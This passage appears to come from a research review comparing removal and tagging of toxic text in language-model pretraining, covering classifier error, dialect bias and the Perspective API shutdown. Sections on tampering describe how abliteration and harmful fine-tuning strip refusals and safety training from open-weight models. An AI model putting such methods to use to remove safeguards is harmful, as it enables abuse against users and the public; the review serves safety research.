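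A developer could try the adapter method in pretraining and release the weights without the toxicity adapter. However, if that adapter holds what the model would otherwise have learned about toxic text, discarding it may also remove the benefit of exposure to that text. Riché and colleagues measured how well their models kept wanted traits, such as answering in French, but not whether the models could still recognise unwanted ones.

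### Tampering with a filtered model

The strongest case for removal comes from *Deep Ignorance*, which pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after removing text about dangerous biology. Its stricter filter removed 8.4% of the documents. The paper then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats. The models resisted 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards in the comparison could withstand. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles also failed to restore the knowledge, but it quickly weakened those safeguards.

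Lee and colleagues' token offers no comparable protection, since placing it before the answer immediately restored the models' full accuracy. For dangerous knowledge in a model with public weights, removal is clearly the better choice, but its protection is incomplete. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt, and the protection failed when the researchers combined this with fine-tuning.

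The researchers doubt that filtering protects against toxicity in the same way. They distinguish knowledge from propensities, which are tendencies such as writing toxic text or trying to carry out harmful requests. Precise scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, and a model that has never seen them can't guess them, but it doesn't need such facts to write toxic text. Earlier filtering results support this explanation, though the researchers present it as speculation. A model trained with Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter could still write toxic text, so nobody would have to teach it to do so from scratch.

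Training data is also easier to get for toxicity than for dangerous knowledge. The *Deep Ignorance* researchers expect getting good data to be the main obstacle for someone who wants to restore dangerous knowledge. They took their own material from biology, chemistry and computer security datasets and tests that they say cost more than $200,000 to make. Toxic forum posts are free and plentiful. In Gehman and colleagues' experiment, about 150,000 toxic web pages were enough to make GPT-2 far more toxic. That model started from unfiltered text, and a filtered one might need more pages, but finding them would not be hard.

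*Deep Ignorance* tested Maini and colleagues' safety-pretrained models and similarly found that filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones. The filters targeted harmful content in general, not just toxicity. The result is still the closest evidence available, and it gives little reason to expect that removing toxic documents would make it hard to fine-tune a model into producing toxic text.

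### Tampering with a tagged model

*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested six of the 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues' project. Abliteration is an edit that removes the direction in a model's activations most closely linked with refusing. It needs no further training, so anyone with the weights can apply it. The researchers gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after the edit, and a stronger language model judged whether each response was a refusal.

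Before the edit, the model trained on safe and rewritten text refused harmful prompts most often of the six, but it lost many of those refusals afterwards. A model trained on the same kinds of text plus harm tags changed little. Adding refusal dialogues instead of tags also helped, and the model trained on the full recipe, which includes both, changed least. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that combining several kinds of safety data spreads the relevant signals through the network, so that removing one direction does less damage.

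Unlike Maini and colleagues' published results, this comparison adds harm tags without refusal dialogues. It is evidence that tags can make refusals more robust, at least against this edit. But the tagged corpus probably also contains the harmful originals, and exposure to them could explain the result equally well. With 50 harmful prompts per model, small differences may be due to chance. The judge also counted only refusals, so useless and dangerous answers scored the same.

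Fine-tuning can undo safety training that withstands abliteration. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports on four safety-trained versions of Llama 3 8B whose average harm scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, barely changed under abliteration. All four scored between 0.66 and 0.87 after later fine-tuning on data with at least 20% harmful examples. The paper also cites earlier research in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples, or even on harmless data, removed a model's safety behavior.

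Another reason to expect fine-tuning to make a tagged model toxic quickly is that the model can already write toxic text. Fine-tuning on untagged toxic posts only has to make that text more likely by default. Prabhumoye and colleagues' larger models had trained on about 11 billion tokens of tagged toxic text, more than 35 times as many as the entire *Deep Ignorance* attack used. A strictly filtered model can already write many milder insults, but it would also have to learn the wording of the worst abuse during fine-tuning.

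A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can partly control this by rejecting uploaded data that contains the tag and running a toxicity classifier on the rest. Fine-tuning on benign data can also weaken safety behavior, so the company would have to test the finished model too.

If the weights are public, the extra risk from tagging depends on what the developer would have released instead. An ordinary model trained on the whole corpus already writes toxic text readily, and a tag mainly makes that text easier to produce. With a filtered model, an abuser would have to collect toxic posts and run a short fine-tuning job, which the tag makes unnecessary. That helps someone without technical skills, but makes little difference to anyone planning harassment on a large scale. To measure how much protection removal adds, researchers could fine-tune a tagged and a filtered model on the same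 toxic posts and count how many posts each needs before its default output turns abusive.

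## What happens when the classifier that assigns the tags is wrong?

Developers cannot read a whole pretraining corpus, so they use a classifier to identify toxic documents to delete or tag. The classifier makes the same mistakes either way, but the damage from some of them depends on whether developers delete or tag the documents it flags.

### The same errors under removal and tagging

In a hypothetical example, 4% of the documents in a corpus of 1,000,000 are toxic. The classifier flags 80% of the toxic documents and wrongly flags 3% of the rest.

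| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic documents | 32,000 | 8,000 |
| Harmless documents | 28,800 | 931,200 |

The classifier correctly labels 97% of harmless documents, but 47% of the documents it flags are harmless. Harmless documents outnumber toxic ones 24 to 1, so even a 3% error rate produces many false alarms. About 0.85% of the unflagged documents are toxic.

The 8,000 toxic documents that the classifier misses do the same damage under filtering and tagging. A filtered model trains on all the unflagged documents, and tagging puts the non-toxic tag in front of those same documents. If both models learned their training text perfectly, the tagged model, when prompted with the non-toxic tag, would produce as much toxic text as the filtered one.

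Filtering deletes the 28,800 false alarms, while a tagged model learns from them but avoids sounding like them after the non-toxic tag. The false alarms also make the toxic tag less reliable, because almost half the text that carries it is harmless.

False alarms are a problem when they cluster in one kind of writing. If the classifier flagged a random sample of harmless documents, the other 931,200 would cover the same subjects in the same styles, and the non-toxic mode would hardly change.

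Some clustering is unavoidable because sources differ in how toxic they are. If the invented classifier ran on Prabhumoye and colleagues' medical grant records (0.1% toxic), 97% of what it flagged would be harmless, compared with 15% for their collection of books (18% toxic).

Real filters can be imprecise. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the text it targeted, but only 44% of the text it flagged was actually hazardous biology.

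### Choosing the threshold

A developer can miss fewer toxic documents by lowering the classifier's threshold. Suppose the hypothetical classifier then catches 95% of toxic documents and wrongly flags 15% of harmless ones. The toxic share of the unflagged text would fall from 0.85% to 0.24%. Filtering would delete 144,000 harmless documents. Tagging would keep every document, but 79% of those tagged as toxic would be harmless.

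Documents the classifier misses seem to matter a good deal, at least when the aim is to keep knowledge out of a model. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish. When even a few Spanish stories got through, the model became much better at predicting Spanish. Rathi and Radford flipped some of their medical classifier's labels at random and found that a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold for filtering made up for a poor classifier in large enough models, but it also made them worse at everything else.

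Neither experiment used tags, and nobody appears to have deliberately corrupted toxicity tags to test the effect. Lowering the threshold for flagging text should harm a tagged model less than a filtered one, since the tagged model trains on the flagged text too. But it still does some harm, because the model's non-toxic output lacks the style of the text the classifier wrongly flagged.

### Errors that fall on particular groups

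The classic evidence of clustered errors comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019). They trained classifiers on two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled. One classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Its overall accuracy was higher on the African American English tweets (94.3% against 87.5%), so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

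Perspective API behaved similarly at the time. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although speakers of African American English understand the second sentence as harmless.

Some of the error came from the labels. When Sap and colleagues told crowdworkers which dialect a tweet was probably in, average ratings of whether it could offend anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1.

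These error rates give a rough idea of what a biased tag would do. If a classifier tags 53.7% of harmless text in one dialect as non-toxic and 91.0% in another, the first dialect becomes 41% rarer relative to the second in text that follows the non-toxic tag. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the rates come from text collected by searching for hate-speech terms, which contained far more offensive language than ordinary web text.

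The harm tag that Maini and colleagues scatter through text has the same weakness, because they insert it wherever their safety scoring finds harm. At Sap and colleagues' rates, a model that learned the tagging pattern perfectly would give the tag a probability of 2.3% in harmless text in African American English, but only 1% in a veiled insult of a kind that the classifier catches one time in five. SafeBeam could then drop the harmless sentence and keep the insult.

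Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) showed in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that this kind of bias reaches a model's output. They applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, all relying on comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic. With one method, the model's perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 on harmless tweets mentioning minority identities. Stronger detoxification widened the gaps. With another method, perplexity on African American English rose from about 3 times to almost 400 times that on white-aligned English.

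Crowdworkers also compared continuations from the detoxified models with those from ordinary GPT-2. The detoxified models did worse when the prompt was in African American English, mainly because their continuations changed the subject.

Xu and colleagues expected models with control codes, such as CTRL, to show the same bias, but did not test one. *FAST* (2022) describes the general problem that when a classifier infers a control code from the text, the code can become spuriously correlated with other features.

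A model trained with tags can learn from wrongly flagged text, but it may use that knowledge less well when prompted with a non-toxic tag. Suppose a company puts a hidden non-toxic tag before every prompt, and a user writes in a dialect that the classifier often flagged. The model has rarely seen that dialect after that tag, so it may understand the user worse than it would with no tag, even though the relevant text was in its corpus.

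A classifier can also miss toxicity in one language that it catches in another. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective API scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Both filtering and tagging would treat the Hindi insult as clean text.

### Four filters, four ideas of toxic text

In their June 2026 audit, Stranisci and colleagues found that the choice of filter greatly affects which text is flagged. Their two word lists and two trained classifiers together flagged 72,659 sentences mentioning gender or regional origin. The table gives the percentage of these sentences that each filter flagged.

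| Group mentioned | Slur list | Sexual-word list | Dolma classifier | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 6.0 | 47.3 | 23.5 | 0.1 |
| Women | 6.0 | 61.4 | 25.5 | 0.2 |
| Cisgender people | 5.7 | 48.5 | 23.0 | 0.1 |
| Transgender people | 3.5 | 76.8 | 20.5 | 0.1 |
| People questioning their gender | 4.8 | 62.3 | 50.9 | 0.1 |
| Central Americans | 0.2 | 99.3 | 8.1 | 0.4 |
| Western Europeans | 15.1 | 46.4 | 29.0 | 0.0 |

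Most of the unevenness comes from the list of sexual words. The Dolma classifier, which was trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments, is the most similar of the four to the classifiers that have assigned toxicity tags. It flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than sentences about cisgender people, but it flagged half of the sentences about people questioning their gender. So a modern classifier can avoid some of the known biases and still have others that nobody has looked for.

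These percentages don't show how much of all the text about a group each filter would remove, because the set contains only sentences that some filter had already flagged. If each sentence was flagged by at least one of the four filters, the rates for each group should add up to at least 100%, but for sentences about men they add up to only 77%. The figures are therefore safer to use for comparing groups than as exact rates.

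The Dolma classifier flagged a sentence describing how doctors scrape a little skin from a wart to examine it. Tagging the sentence instead of filtering it out would keep this fact in the corpus, but it would also teach the model to associate medical descriptions of this kind with abuse.

### Would finer tags help?

Tagging smaller units of text should reduce some errors. If a classifier would flag a long page because of one quoted insult, tagging each sentence separately would limit the error to the quotation. Rathi and Radford found that a strong classifier trained on a weak one's labels outperformed the weak one at labelling tokens but did worse than it at labelling documents.

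Perspective API's input limit is another reason to prefer short passages. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the API scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit missing from its published documentation. Prabhumoye and colleagues tagged samples of 2,000 tokens, or roughly 8,000 characters of English. If the limit applied when they scored their corpus, each tag was based on about the first 6% of a sample. The model would then have trained on many abusive passages in samples tagged non-toxic, and tagging might work better than their results suggest.

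A developer can also leave text untagged when its toxicity is uncertain, as Prabhumoye and colleagues did, so that a smaller share of the text under each tag is mislabeled. Tagging text with exact toxicity scores is less promising, since it steered their models much less effectively than using two fixed values.

Another approach is to add a category. A news report about a racist attack and a post calling for one may share much of their vocabulary, so a single toxicity score can easily fail to distinguish them.

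*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) separates web pages into three classes. Toxic pages promote or carry out harm, topical pages discuss it neutrally, and safe pages are unrelated to it. The scheme covers hate and violence, sexual content, illegal activities, self-harm, and ideological harm such as misinformation.

The researchers wrote a detailed prompt for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and tested it on 491 pages that two experts had labelled. They then used GPT-4o's labels to train HarmFormer, a classifier that is much smaller and so practical to run on a corpus. Precision is the share of flagged pages that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic pages that the classifier flags.

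| Classifier | Labels it was tested against | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | Experts | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o with the prompt | Experts | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| HarmFormer | GPT-4o with the prompt | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| HarmFormer, hate and violence only | GPT-4o with the prompt | 0.59 | 0.44 |

HarmFormer's scores measure its agreement with another classifier that also makes mistakes, so its accuracy by the experts' standard is probably lower. Precision would also fall on a real corpus. About a third of the experts' pages were toxic, compared with the 4.1% that Mendu and colleagues found in Common Crawl. At that lower rate, the prompt's error rates would give a precision of about 36%. The true figure is probably higher, because the test pages were unusually hard to classify.

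HarmFormer performs worst on hate and violence, the category closest to toxicity. Most of its false positives were pages that only report a hateful or violent incident and so belong in the topical class.

The distinction is still worth pursuing because topical text is common. In C4, topical pages about hate and violence made up 2.8% of the corpus, and toxic ones made up 0.3%. If a two-way classifier wrongly flagged one topical page in ten, nearly half of the pages it flagged in this category would be reporting, history or criticism.

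Nobody appears to have pretrained a model with a separate tag for topical text. Mendu and colleagues leave even training on data filtered by their scheme to future work. Korbak and colleagues' threshold probably put the bad token on any sentence reporting a slur. A separate tag could address this by letting the model learn to discuss abuse under one tag and produce it only under another.

The topical mode would probably produce more toxic text than the safe one. Mendu and colleagues gave six base models opening passages chosen to invite harmful continuations. The models produced toxic text after 9.6% of the safe openings and 12.3% of the safe and topical openings combined, so the rate for topical openings alone must have been higher than 12.3%.

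Adding a third tag also means choosing which tag to use by default. An assistant that always ran with the safe tag might avoid talking about racism at all. It may be simpler to keep two tags and use the three-way classifier to put topical pages on the non-toxic side. Most of the benefit would then come from separating toxic and non-toxic pages more accurately rather than from a third tag.

### When the classifier grades its own work

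If a model trained on the invented corpus perfectly reproduces the text tagged non-toxic, about 0.85% of the documents it writes will be toxic. If these contain kinds of abuse that the classifier always misses, testing the model with the same classifier won't reveal them. And if the model has stopped writing in a dialect that the classifier tends to mislabel as toxic, its toxicity score will improve.

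A second classifier can catch the first one's errors only if it makes different mistakes. Detoxify is a poor check on Perspective API because it learned from comments released by Jigsaw, the company that built Perspective API. According to its documentation, Detoxify also scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with published versions.

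Gao and colleagues used web addresses as tags, which avoids the errors of a toxicity classifier. But an address can't separate the abusive posts on a site from the helpful ones.

### Scoring costs and the end of Perspective API

Running a classifier over a corpus takes little compute compared with pretraining. Scoring a token takes about two arithmetic operations per classifier parameter, while training on it takes about six per model parameter. HarmFormer has 149 million parameters, so using it to score the training text of an 8.3-billion-parameter model would add about 0.6% to the training compute. Filtering and tagging both need this step. Good labels for training the classifier are harder to get than the compute to run it, and correcting a mistake found after pretraining means pretraining again.

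As of early December 2026, Perspective API is due to shut down at the end of the month. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or higher quotas after February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that had used the service to filter training data and 61 that had used it to evaluate language models.

The shutdown affects much of the evidence about toxicity tags, including Gehman and colleagues' test and Prabhumoye and colleagues' comparison of tagging with filtering. Such results were already fragile. After an earlier retraining of the service, rescoring the same outputs changed the ranking of 37 models on a widely used benchmark.

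Korbak and colleagues' experiment is easier to repeat because it used Detoxify, which is open. For the other experiments, researchers can use the Perspective API scores that Hartmann and colleagues have published for 5.9 million passages from 77 datasets. They can measure how much a replacement classifier's scores differ from these, then compare tagging and filtering again using the replacement.
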